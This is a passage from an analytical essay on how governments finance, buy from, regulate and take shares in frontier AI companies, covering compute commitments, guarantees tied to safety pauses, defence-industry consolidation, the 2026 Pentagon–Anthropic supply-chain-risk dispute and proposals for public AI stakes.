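Lehane's letter also describes Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme with partners such as Oracle. It had six announced sites and plans for more than $400 billion of investment over three years, toward a goal of $500 billion. Altman put OpenAI's total commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years.

Anthropic's commitments were of similar size a year later. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company's securities filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so at that rate the commitments equalled about 13 years of sales. Revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, which makes the commitments look less reckless, but if growth stops early, Anthropic will not be able to pay for all of them.

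A commitment to buy computing power is not a debt, and a company in trouble may be able to renegotiate it. But the supplier may have borrowed money to build the data centre because it expected that income. Losses from an AI company's failure could therefore reach banks and pension funds that never lent it money.

### When a failure becomes the public's problem

Officials in 2008 called an institution "systemically significant" if its collapse would impose heavy losses on its creditors, cast doubt on similar firms and make borrowing more expensive for everyone else. The IMF adds that even a smaller bank can be dangerous if it has many connections to others or provides a service that nobody else can.

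AI companies do not fit this description very well. If OpenAI closed, most people who use ChatGPT could quickly switch to Claude or Gemini. A hospital with software built on OpenAI's models would also have alternatives, though switching would take longer. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, argues that there is no parallel with the banks, because failure is a normal part of the technology business. AI companies also do not have depositors who can all demand their money at once, so a court would usually have time to sell the data centres and keep the service running.

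The financial connections are harder to dismiss. Warren's letter mentions "circular spending arrangements", in which, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chipmaker's chips. If the AI company fails, the chipmaker loses both an investment and a customer. If AI earned much less than investors expected, several developers could fail together, leaving customers with fewer alternatives.

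Even then, the government could protect the public without protecting the company. After 2008 Congress gave regulators the power to wind up a large failing bank in an orderly way, and GAO found that rating agencies and large investors cited it as a key reason to expect fewer rescues. Congress could do something similar for AI developers, keeping essential services running while shareholders and lenders took their losses. The law would also have to control who could buy the company's models, so that a dangerous one did not go to the highest bidder, but this would not require a guarantee.

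### Whether safety could justify a guarantee

A developer that is running out of money may release a model early or lay off the people who test it. A guarantee would ease that pressure for a while, but it would also let the company borrow more and build faster. The insured state banks of the 1920s are a discouraging precedent. Lenders who could lose their money if a model caused a disaster have some reason to ask about safety, and a full guarantee would remove that reason.

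The case is better for a narrow guarantee tied to a pause. Suppose a developer has contracts to pay $60 billion a year for computers, and officials order it to stop training for six months. It still owes $30 billion for that period, much of it for machines it is not allowed to use. A company in that position will resist the order, and one considering a voluntary pause will probably decide against it. The government could offer to lend the developer the money it owes during an ordered halt, at a rate high enough that nobody would want the loan otherwise. The loan would not cover losses from ordinary business mistakes.

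This would still be a subsidy, since investors would worry less about the cost of a halt and lend more freely. It might also reward the company whose model was dangerous enough to need stopping. Officials could limit both effects by charging developers for the cover in advance and charging more to those with weaker safety measures. The deposit insurance created in 1933 did not charge riskier banks more.

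American banking also offers a model that used no government money. Before the Civil War, Indiana, Ohio and Iowa ran insurance schemes in which about thirty banks in each were liable for one another's losses. This gave the banks strong reasons to inspect one another, and they had the power to enforce rules. Calomiris and White found that these schemes suffered virtually no losses and ended only because of a federal tax on state banknotes. Schemes elsewhere with many members and limited liability failed.

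There are few frontier developers, so they could in principle inspect one another in the same way. But each would have to open its laboratories to its closest competitors, and the group could use its rules to keep newcomers out. An AI disaster might also cost more than all of them together could pay, which would leave the government as the insurer.

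## The state as main customer: the defence case

A guarantee is worth most to a company that might go bankrupt. A government can also keep a company in business by buying from it, and for warships, fighter aircraft and missiles it is almost the only buyer. Economists call a market with a single buyer a monopsony. Such a buyer can make its suppliers very hard to replace and dictate to them in ways an ordinary customer could not.

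### How one customer makes and breaks suppliers

Secrecy keeps many newcomers out. An American company needs a security clearance to do classified work, but it cannot apply for one on its own. A government agency or a contractor that already has clearance must sponsor it, so a newcomer needs to secure classified work before it can get the clearance required to do it.

Military programmes also last a long time. Lockheed Martin won the competition to build the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the American armed forces expect to fly it into the 2070s or later. Most of the money for upgrades and spare parts goes to the original suppliers. A company that lost in 2001 may wait decades for another chance, and its designers will leave in the meantime.

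The Pentagon's purchasing rules also favour large sellers. A contractor paid according to its costs must record those costs in a form that government auditors accept. This takes specialised staff and software, which cost a large seller less per sale than a small one.

The same specialisation gives the buyer power over its suppliers, but the price depends on which side would lose less by walking away. Suppose a company spends $300 million on a factory that can make only one kind of missile, and the army plans to buy 300 of them. Each missile costs another $1 million to make, so the company needs $2 million apiece to break even. Once the factory is built, the company would rather accept $1.2 million than close, and the army knows this. But if no other factory can make the missile, the army might pay $4 million rather than go without.

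### The "Last Supper"

In 1993 Les Aspin, the defence secretary, invited the heads of the largest American arms makers to dinner at the Pentagon. The Cold War had ended, and spending on new weapons had fallen by more than half from its peak in the 1980s. William Perry, Aspin's deputy, told the guests that there were too many companies for the remaining orders and that the government would not pay to keep them all open. Norman Augustine, who ran Martin Marietta, called the dinner the "Last Supper".

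The Pentagon also helped to pay for the mergers. Under a policy it adopted that year, a merged contractor could charge the government for closing plants and moving or dismissing workers, if officials expected the merger to save the government more than it paid. Critics in Congress called this "payoffs for layoffs". Spending $100 million to close a half-empty factory is a good deal if later weapons cost $200 million less. But the government was paying certain costs in return for forecast savings, and the contractors helped to prepare the forecasts.

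Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta in 1995, and Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997. But in 1998 the government opposed Lockheed Martin's planned purchase of Northrop Grumman, and the companies gave up. In *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022), the Defense Department counted 51 aerospace and defence prime contractors (companies that sell directly to the department) in the 1990s and five in 2022. The number of tactical missile makers had fallen from 13 to three, and the number of fixed-wing aircraft makers from eight to three. Some of these companies would surely have disappeared even without the 1993 Pentagon dinner, because the orders had gone.

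Carpenter and Moss count a policy as captured only if the industry itself brought it about. Here the state asked for consolidation, because officials preferred a few busy factories to many idle ones. However, Lawrence Korb, a former assistant defence secretary, argued in *Merger Mania* (1996) that company heads had pressed for the subsidy. The companies may therefore have captured the subsidy but not the policy of consolidation, though that policy protected the surviving companies just as well as if they had captured it.

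### What the mergers changed

*The Impact of Industry Consolidation on Government Procurement* (2020), by the economists Rodrigo Carril and Mark Duggan, studies the effects of defence mergers. A merger between two missile makers concentrates the market for missiles but not the market for boots. Carril and Duggan therefore compared how the Pentagon's contracts changed in markets that the mergers affected more and in those they affected less.

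Consolidation made buying less competitive. The Pentagon spent a larger share of its money on contracts awarded without competition or after only one bid. It also shifted more of the risk to taxpayers by moving from fixed-price contracts, under which the company pays for any overrun, towards cost-plus contracts, under which the government pays the company's costs plus a fee.

The effect on cost was less clear. Carril and Duggan found no evidence that consolidation significantly raised the cost of large weapons programmes or total spending in the affected markets. From this they infer that the government's power as a buyer stopped the merged companies from charging more. This is plausible, but weapons programmes are few and very different from one another, so a moderate rise in cost would be hard to detect. The study cannot show what the companies that disappeared would have invented.

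### The Pentagon starts buying AI

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon reached agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI under which the companies would adapt their models for military use. Each agreement was worth up to $200 million, and Anthropic's ran for two years. Having four suppliers at least avoided the dependence that the mergers had created.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had a top-secret clearance that had taken 18 months to obtain. These details come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in California, set out what neither side disputed about the quarrel that followed.

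The AI companies do not depend on the Pentagon the way Lockheed Martin does. An agreement worth at most $100 million a year is tiny beside the $17 billion Anthropic took in during the third quarter of 2026. Losing the Pentagon's business would by itself have done Anthropic little harm. But many of the AI companies' other customers also sell to the Pentagon, which gives it influence far beyond its own purchases.

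### The quarrel with Anthropic

Anthropic's terms allowed military users to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

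Amodei and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, exchanged draft contract language by email from December. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep sabotaged equipment out of military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats conflicted, because the second implied that the military needed a supplier the first would label a security risk.

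Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access requested. The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. He signed the formal papers on 3 March.

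The Pentagon's case rested on a principle many people would accept, that an elected government should decide how its armed forces fight, within the law. A supplier that forbids lawful uses takes part of that decision for itself. Michael also had a practical complaint. He said Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception, which would be a poor arrangement in the middle of a battle. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

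Michael went further in the memorandum that justified the designation, describing Claude as "a black box controlled by a hostile party" and warning that Anthropic might disable it or change its behaviour during a war. The government later retreated from much of this, conceding that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, which might secretly train its own moral views into a future model.

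Amodei told Michael that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without supervision, and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can do with data about millions of citizens. He also pointed out that Anthropic did not make operational decisions. The company could not see what the military asked Claude or shut down a model the military had installed, so its limits were only contract terms. Amodei confirmed that Anthropic had no objection to the operation Michael mentioned, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

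That offer answers much of the Pentagon's argument from principle, since a general who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere. The Pentagon did have a reason to do more than end its own contract, because software it bought from others might contain Claude. That would justify excluding Claude from military systems, but not barring a company that makes army boots from using Claude for its payroll.

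### What the rivals accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. xAI accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work a few days before the deadline, and Google reportedly accepted similar wording in April.

OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It said the Pentagon could use its models for all lawful purposes, but that the contract also recorded limits on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI would keep its own safety software running and have cleared engineers involved. Amodei called these protections "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), he apologised on 5 March for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views.

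His criticism had some substance. OpenAI's limits on weapons referred largely to what law and Pentagon policy already required, and a defence secretary can change Pentagon policy. Anthropic wanted limits that would remain if the policy changed. But OpenAI had some ability to enforce its terms through its software and engineers, while Anthropic had only a contract.

OpenAI stood to gain from the ban, which removed a competitor from a market OpenAI was entering. It still said publicly that the Pentagon should not have designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and so did four technology trade associations, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Suppliers that expect to negotiate with the same customer have good reason to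 worry about how it punishes a refusal.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, and one of them sends any challenge straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Lin in San Francisco suspended the ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the first designation. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the second designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

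On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that officials had punished it to "make a public example" of it for criticising them, which violated its right to free speech, and had given it no chance to respond first. The law in her case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She thought the government's own conduct undermined its claim to fear this. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "we are very close here". By April, officials were discussing with Anthropic how to use its new Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

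The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the law in that case also covers people who "otherwise manipulate" a system, which the majority read to include open, well-meant restrictions. The question was therefore "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, calls the precedent troubling. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

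At the hearing in May, two of the three judges questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth's decision at all (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). The third, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented from the ruling, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Frazier similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words showed which threats it had in mind (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026). Henderson seems to have the stronger argument, because on the majority's reading almost any licence term that the Pentagon thinks unreasonable could make a supplier a security risk.

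On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that American companies would otherwise risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree to the rehearing, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

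While that request is pending, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its supply chain under the second law. Lin's ruling prevents it from stopping contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic and blocks the president's government-wide ban. Many contractors may not rely on the distinction between Pentagon work and unrelated business. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advised them to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether.

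### What the refusal suggests about motive

Anthropic had a clearance, a contract and a product that the defence secretary admired, and it could have kept them all by accepting a clause that xAI had accepted. A company that wanted above all to be close to the state would probably have signed, so the refusal is evidence about Anthropic's motives. This is the reasoning behind costly signals, which holds that people learn more from an action that someone with other motives would avoid.

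How much we learn depends on what Anthropic expected to lose. Its executives knew on 24 February that Hegseth was threatening much more than the contract. The company later told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", a large loss for a company that had taken in about $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. As the plaintiff, Anthropic had a reason to make the estimate large, but more than a hundred business customers did contact it in alarm, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work on a federal drug-agency contract.

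Anthropic may also have expected to win in court. Suppose it stood to lose $3 billion, thought it an even bet that Hegseth would carry out his threat, and gave itself two chances in three of a court quickly blocking the measures. Its expected loss would be

$3 billion × ½ × ⅓ = $500 million,

which is much less than $3 billion but still more than twice the most the contract could have paid. The expectation of victory makes the refusal cheaper without explaining why Anthropic wanted to refuse. It also turned out to be only half right.

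Anthropic may have kept its limits to protect its reputation. A company known for safety would look foolish if it dropped its two best-known limits under pressure. Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for "public relations", and Claude did reach the top of Apple's American free-app chart within days of the ban. However, the limits had been in the military's terms from the start, long before there was any publicity to gain, and the private emails were respectful and detailed. Anthropic could have been protecting its reputation all along, but it could not have planned on a quarrel with the president.

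Anthropic's interest in keeping its staff loyal is harder to separate from principle. Its founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and many of its engineers joined for the same reason. They could find other well-paid jobs quickly. If Amodei had signed and some of his best researchers had left, the loss might have exceeded anything the Pentagon paid. The brief from OpenAI and Google employees suggests that engineers across the industry cared about the issue. If this explanation is right, the company acts on its employees' principles, which may restrain it about as well as its chief executive's would, as long as the employees keep them.

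Hegseth's explanation was that Anthropic wanted "veto power" over military operations. Anthropic's request to approve exceptions gives this some support. But a company seeking control would hardly have relied on a contract it could not monitor, or offered to help its customer leave.

Sincere concern about these two uses fits the record best, probably together with concern for staff and reputation. This is much weaker evidence about why Anthropic wants frontier models regulated. Anthropic lost a customer and gave its rivals an opening by refusing the Pentagon, while a licensing law might cost those rivals more than it cost Anthropic. Its executives could be sincere about autonomous weapons and still like the commercial effects of a licence.

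## The state as shareholder

A government that owns shares in an AI company has a financial interest in how well the company does, which the Pentagon did not have when it quarrelled with Anthropic. In 2026 OpenAI reportedly offered the United States 5 per cent of the company while officials were deciding when its most powerful models could be widely released.

### What a state can own

State shareholdings differ in how much money and how much control they bring.

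- Passive stake. The state gains or loses with the share price, but it has no seat on the board and does not use its votes against the management.
- Voting stake. The state votes its shares like any other owner. If it has more than half the votes, it can choose the board.
- Golden share. The share that carries the veto is usually worth almost nothing as an investment, so the state gets control without much reason to care about profits.
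- Public wealth fund. A separate body holds shares on behalf of citizens and pays out some of the returns. Its rules determine whether it votes.

The rescues of 2008 and 2009 put capital into the banks and left the US government owning about 60 per cent of the carmaker General Motors (GM) and 92 per cent of the insurer AIG. These stakes gave the government control, but it aimed to prevent a collapse and then sell. Patterson and Mallaby, in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, date the last AIG sale to about 2012 and the last GM sale to about 2013. The government made roughly $23 billion on AIG and lost roughly $10 billion on GM.

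The government took about 10 per cent of Intel in August 2025 without a comparable emergency. It paid largely with grants that Congress had already approved for chip factories. The stake is formally passive, since the government got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. But Mallaby cites a New York Times report that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had called the heads of other technology companies, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and urged them to consider Intel when they needed chips. Few shareholders with 10 per cent of a company have that kind of access.

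Intel's share price rose about fivefold within a year. Part of the gain came from a general rise in chip stocks, though Mallaby notes that Intel far outpaced the industry index. Malay Mail (2026) reported in May that the government's investment of about $10 billion had grown to more than $50 billion, and that Trump thought he could sell the shares slowly. Mallaby doubts that the government will ever realise the gain, because a big sale would push down the share price of a company it is trying to support.

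US Steel gave the government a golden share in 2025 to win approval for its takeover by Japan's Nippon Steel. The share lets the government veto plant closures and some other decisions, according to *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026). Within months, officials had reportedly used the threat of a veto to keep work going at a steel plant in Granite City, Illinois. In May 2026 the government also took stakes in nine quantum computing companies, including IBM.

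By July 2026 CFR had counted 30 announced deals of this kind since January 2025, worth $26.7 billion. Jonathan Hillman, whose team keeps the count, told Patterson and Mallaby that most of them met two conditions: the industry mattered to national security, and private investors were not putting enough money into it. He thinks quantum computing qualifies, because a hostile state that developed it first might break the encryption that banks and telephones rely on. Mallaby was less sure, since Google's parent company alone spends almost $1 billion a year on it. OpenAI clearly meets the first condition, but it is hard to argue that investors have underfunded it.

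### The proposals for AI companies

In early 2025, Sam Altman pitched Trump on handing over OpenAI shares, according to NOTUS's *Trump’s Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies*. The Miami Herald reported that the idea resembled OpenAI's later proposal for AI companies to jointly donate shares to start a fund.

Trump publicly took up the idea on 5 June 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, quotes him talking about "a partnership in this revolution". Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported that people in the industry had discussed stakes of 1 to 5 per cent.

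Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger share. The bill he announced on 18 June would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a commission would hold the shares and vote them to block decisions that hurt the public. Sanders said Americans needed "the ability to slow it down", so his fund is meant to control the companies as well as share their profits.

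According to the summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would cover any company with at least $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, data centres or advanced robotics. The president would nominate the seven commissioners from a list drawn up by Congress. One would have to be an expert in AI safety, and no more than four could belong to the same party. The fund would pay out 5 per cent of its value each year. If it were worth $7 trillion, that would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. AI companies pay out far less than 5 per cent of their value in dividends, so the fund would have to sell shares to raise most of the money, and each sale would reduce its votes.

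The bill would also be awkward to carry out. American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes it, points out that companies would have to pay with newly issued shares. If a company with 100 shares issued 50 more to the government, the government would own only a third of the company. To give the government half, it would have to issue 100. Reason (2026) adds that the government could tax shares issued later.

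The bill would be hard on new companies. Large companies have already spent their early investors' money, and a tax cannot undo that. But anyone backing a new company would know that half of it would go to the state once it reached $200 million in receipts, so they would pay much less for its shares or invest elsewhere. Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that David Sacks, who had attacked Amodei's proposals as regulatory capture, called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation.

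On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5 per cent stake, worth $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation from its March funding round. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the report, Altman wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same share to a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests some of the state's oil income and pays residents a yearly dividend. Another possibility was to put the shares into "Trump accounts", the government's investment accounts for children. The talks were at an early stage, and a deal might need an act of Congress.

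Anthropic had not discussed a government stake with the White House, a source told Reuters, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). But it did not object to public ownership in general. The Sanders summary quotes an Anthropic proposal for national wealth funds "with stakes in AI".

A government stake in the AI companies was still possible in the autumn, but there was no agreement. Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that in an interview on 28 September Trump ruled out nationalising the companies. When the interviewers asked why the government did not take shares in them as it had in Intel, he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that."

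In October Anthropic announced its own plan. *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI* (Diamandis, 2026) reports that the company will put 5 per cent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approve, and that its board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by half. At the reported valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, the first 5 per cent would be worth $75 billion to $100 billion. Anthropic announced the plan about a week before it filed to sell shares to the public, a good time for favourable publicity. But the plan needs only its stockholders' consent, so Anthropic can give shares away without bargaining with the officials who review its models.

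### Why OpenAI might give shares away

OpenAI's stated reason for the proposal is that the public should share in the gains from AI. In Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, one investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic called it a "political move" to win favour with the administration, and other investors thought it looked like a publicity stunt. Hillman has described it as closer to political insurance than to industrial policy. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit.

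Mallaby thinks OpenAI needs money, or at least investors' confidence. In his view, a government stake would amount to an implicit guarantee, because investors would expect Washington to support Altman and send contracts his way, as it had for Intel. This surprised Patterson, who thought OpenAI had plenty of access to capital.

The gift of a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI could pay for itself fairly easily. The existing shareholders would be no worse off if the company's value rose 5.3 per cent, from $852 billion to about $897 billion. A rise of that size would not be surprising if investors believed that the government would then help OpenAI win customers or avoid delays. Trump has described the Intel deal as this kind of exchange. In a transcript published by Senate Democrats, he said of the stake, "It was given to us by our helping."

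OpenAI wanted its rivals to give the same share, which counts against the idea that it was trying to buy special treatment. A company seeking the government's favour would prefer to be the only one offering. Asking everyone to contribute makes more sense if Altman wanted to protect the whole industry, perhaps from a tax like Sanders's, or if he did not want OpenAI's investors to pay for a public benefit while Google's paid nothing. But asking rivals to join also makes the offer less risky to announce. Google's and Meta's shareholders would resist giving away far larger sums, and if OpenAI insisted that they join, it might never have to give up any shares.

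Altman had pitched the idea more than a year before the news, when no one was reviewing OpenAI's models in this way, so it did not originate with Washington's delay of GPT-5.6. But the news came days after the delay, which looks suspicious, and the delay may explain why he raised the idea again.

### What a delay costs a state with shares

Suppose the government owns 5 per cent of OpenAI and nothing in its competitors. Officials test a new model and find that it is unusually good at breaking into computer systems. They could ask OpenAI to hold it back for six months while its engineers fix the problem. Investors expect the delay to cost OpenAI customers, and its value falls by a tenth, or $85.2 billion. The government's loss is

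$852 billion × 10% × 5% = $4.26 billion.

If the same administration controls the shares and the review, it has a $4.26 billion incentive to allow the model's release. Even without an order to cheat, an official who has to choose between a four-month and a six-month delay on uncertain evidence may choose the one they know the president would prefer.

Even if the government owned no shares, it would lose money from the delay because it taxes profits. The federal tax on company profits is 21 per cent, so the $85.2 billion that shareholders lose after tax corresponds to about $108 billion of expected profit before tax. The government loses the other $22.6 billion or so in tax revenue. That is more than five times what it would lose on its shares, and no conflict-of-interest rule can remove it.

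The $22.6 billion tax loss is an upper figure because most of OpenAI's lost customers would go elsewhere. If Google and Anthropic picked up three-quarters of the lost profit and paid the same tax rate, the government would lose less than $6 billion in tax. If they picked up all of it, the government would lose no tax but would still lose $4.26 billion on its OpenAI shares. So the shares matter most when customers can easily switch, which is when the government would otherwise have the least financial reason to be lenient.

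In that case, the shares could change a decision. Suppose the delay would cut the chance of an accident costing the public $500 billion by one percentage point, which makes it worth $5 billion. A government without shares would gain by ordering the delay. A government with 5 per cent would come out only $740 million ahead, and one with 10 per cent would lose about $3.5 billion. Officials in Washington are unlikely to do this calculation, but it shows how owning shares could discourage a government from ordering a delay.

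A share price is also much more visible than future tax revenue, so a president can more easily claim credit for it. Trump has repeatedly told interviewers what the Intel stake is worth, and complained to Fortune, "Do I get credit for it?" If the government held OpenAI shares and they fell on the day officials announced a delay, newspapers would report the fall the next morning as a loss to taxpayers.

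The government could also profit by delaying a competitor of a company it partly owns. If it held up a model from Anthropic and $100 billion of business value moved to OpenAI, its 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would gain $5 billion. The delay would raise Anthropic's costs without OpenAI having to lobby for it.

Altman's version, in which every leading developer gives 5 per cent, would largely remove that problem. If customers moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, the government would lose on one holding and gain on the other. But it would profit from whatever made the whole group more profitable, including weak competition between its members, and lose money if a newcomer in which it had no shares took their customers. Deutscher notes that nobody knows whether the White House would want stakes in younger laboratories such as AMI Labs, founded by the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

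Lawsuits raise the same difficulty. If a court ordered OpenAI to pay $100 billion after a disaster, a government that owned 5 per cent of the company would bear about $5 billion of the cost. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said in September that the administration would not give AI companies a "liability shield" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). This was easier for him to say because the Treasury owned no part of them.

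A stake gives the state some reason to want safety, because an accident could destroy the value of its shares. But the state can lose at most $42.6 billion that way, while the public could lose many times more. If the state wants shares for the sake of safety, a golden share with a veto over releases would be better, because the state would have almost nothing to lose by using it. However, the veto would be a licensing power held by whoever controlled the share, and they might use it for other purposes. The government seems to have used its golden share in US Steel to save jobs.

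### How officials treat what the public owns

GM is an example of a government being generous to a company it owned. American tax law limits how far a company can use past losses to reduce its tax bill after its ownership changes, mainly to stop people buying failed companies for their losses. The Treasury exempted companies it had rescued from some of these limits. Mark Ramseyer and Eric Rasmusen, in *Can the Treasury Exempt Its Own Companies from Tax?* (2011), objected that this let GM keep about $45 billion of past losses, which could save it almost $16 billion at the 35 per cent tax rate of the time. Keeping the losses also made GM's shares easier to sell at a good price, so the rescue looked cheaper than it was. Officials could reasonably reply that the limits were never meant for rescues, but Ford received no such help.

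Broader evidence comes from environmental law. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared publicly and privately owned facilities in the United States that had to follow the same rules. Public power plants and hospitals were about 9 per cent more likely than private ones to violate the Clean Air Act, and those that did were about 20 per cent less likely to be fined. Public water utilities also broke the Safe Drinking Water Act's health rules more often than private ones and were less likely to face penalties.

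Konisky and Teodoro's explanation is mostly political. A city that cleans up its power plant has to raise prices or taxes, which voters dislike, so complaining to other politicians about the regulator may be easier. Fines also work badly on public bodies, because taxpayers pay them and no owner loses money.

These figures are not a reliable forecast for OpenAI. The facilities mostly belonged to local governments and were regulated by a different level of government, so the regulators usually had no money at stake. The public also owned the facilities outright, whereas private investors would still hold most of OpenAI's shares, and a fine would hurt them as much as before. The political route does carry over, because a company with the federal government as a shareholder would have an obvious place to appeal when a regulator displeased it. OpenAI's regulator and its government shareholder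 would also be parts of the same government, which should make the appeal easier.

### Sharing the gains

The best argument for public ownership is that it would give people a share in the machines if AI takes over much of the work they are paid for. Mallaby points out that the richest 1 per cent of Americans own nearly a third of the country's wealth, while the poorer half own about 2.5 per cent. If AI raises the income of owners and lowers that of workers, people who live on wages will lose unless they also own assets. AI shares would rise in value if AI took people's jobs, so they would work as a kind of insurance. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics of the government's stakes also overlook their "civic dividends".

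The proposed gifts are too small to insure anyone against much. OpenAI's $42.6 billion would be a one-time payment of about $125 per American. If a fund kept the money and paid out 5 per cent a year, as Sanders's would, each person would get around $6 a year. Mallaby calculated that dividing 5 per cent of the 12 largest American companies involved in AI, including Apple, among people under 18 would still give each of them less than $20,000. Diamandis estimates that Anthropic's fund and a gift of SpaceX shares from Musk to American children together equal about two days of the country's pay.

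Such a fund could also take too long to build. Alaska's began in 1976, paid its first dividend six years later, and paid each resident $1,000 in 2025. It also receives new oil money every year, whereas a gift of shares would be a single contribution. Patterson, who has worked with such funds for nearly thirty years, doubts that an American one could be ready by the time workers needed it.

Congress could raise similar sums through tax. OpenAI's shareholders keep 79 cents of each dollar of profit after federal tax, and 5 per cent of that is about 4 cents. Raising the company's tax rate from 21 to 25 per cent would therefore give the government about as much as a 5 per cent stake, without giving officials an interest in its share price or a reason to favour it. A tax on all AI companies would also reach those that never offered the government anything. However, a company making losses pays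 no profit tax, perhaps for years, while its shares have a value now. Axios mentions a tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process, which would raise money whether or not the companies made a profit. But customers would bear part of that tax, and it would be heaviest on companies that sell a lot of cheap AI, which may well be the newer ones.

The government could also help people buy and keep shares in a wide range of companies. Cannon (2026), in *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout*, proposes accounts that would give adults a stake in technology stocks, much as the Trump accounts give children a start in investing. If OpenAI made up 2 per cent of such an account, a delay that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth would cost the holder 0.2 per cent, less any gains on shares in Google and other rivals. The government would not own the shares, so the Treasury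 would lose nothing on them and the commerce secretary would have no holding to protect. The accounts would return less than OpenAI shares if OpenAI won the race outright, and they would do little for people with no money to invest unless the government contributed.

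## Permission to slow down together

AI companies have also asked for an exemption from competition law so that they can agree to develop new models more slowly. Unlike loans, contracts and share purchases, an exemption would put no public money at stake. In most industries, rivals who agree to produce less form a cartel, and in the United States their managers can go to prison for it.

### One set of payoffs, two agreements

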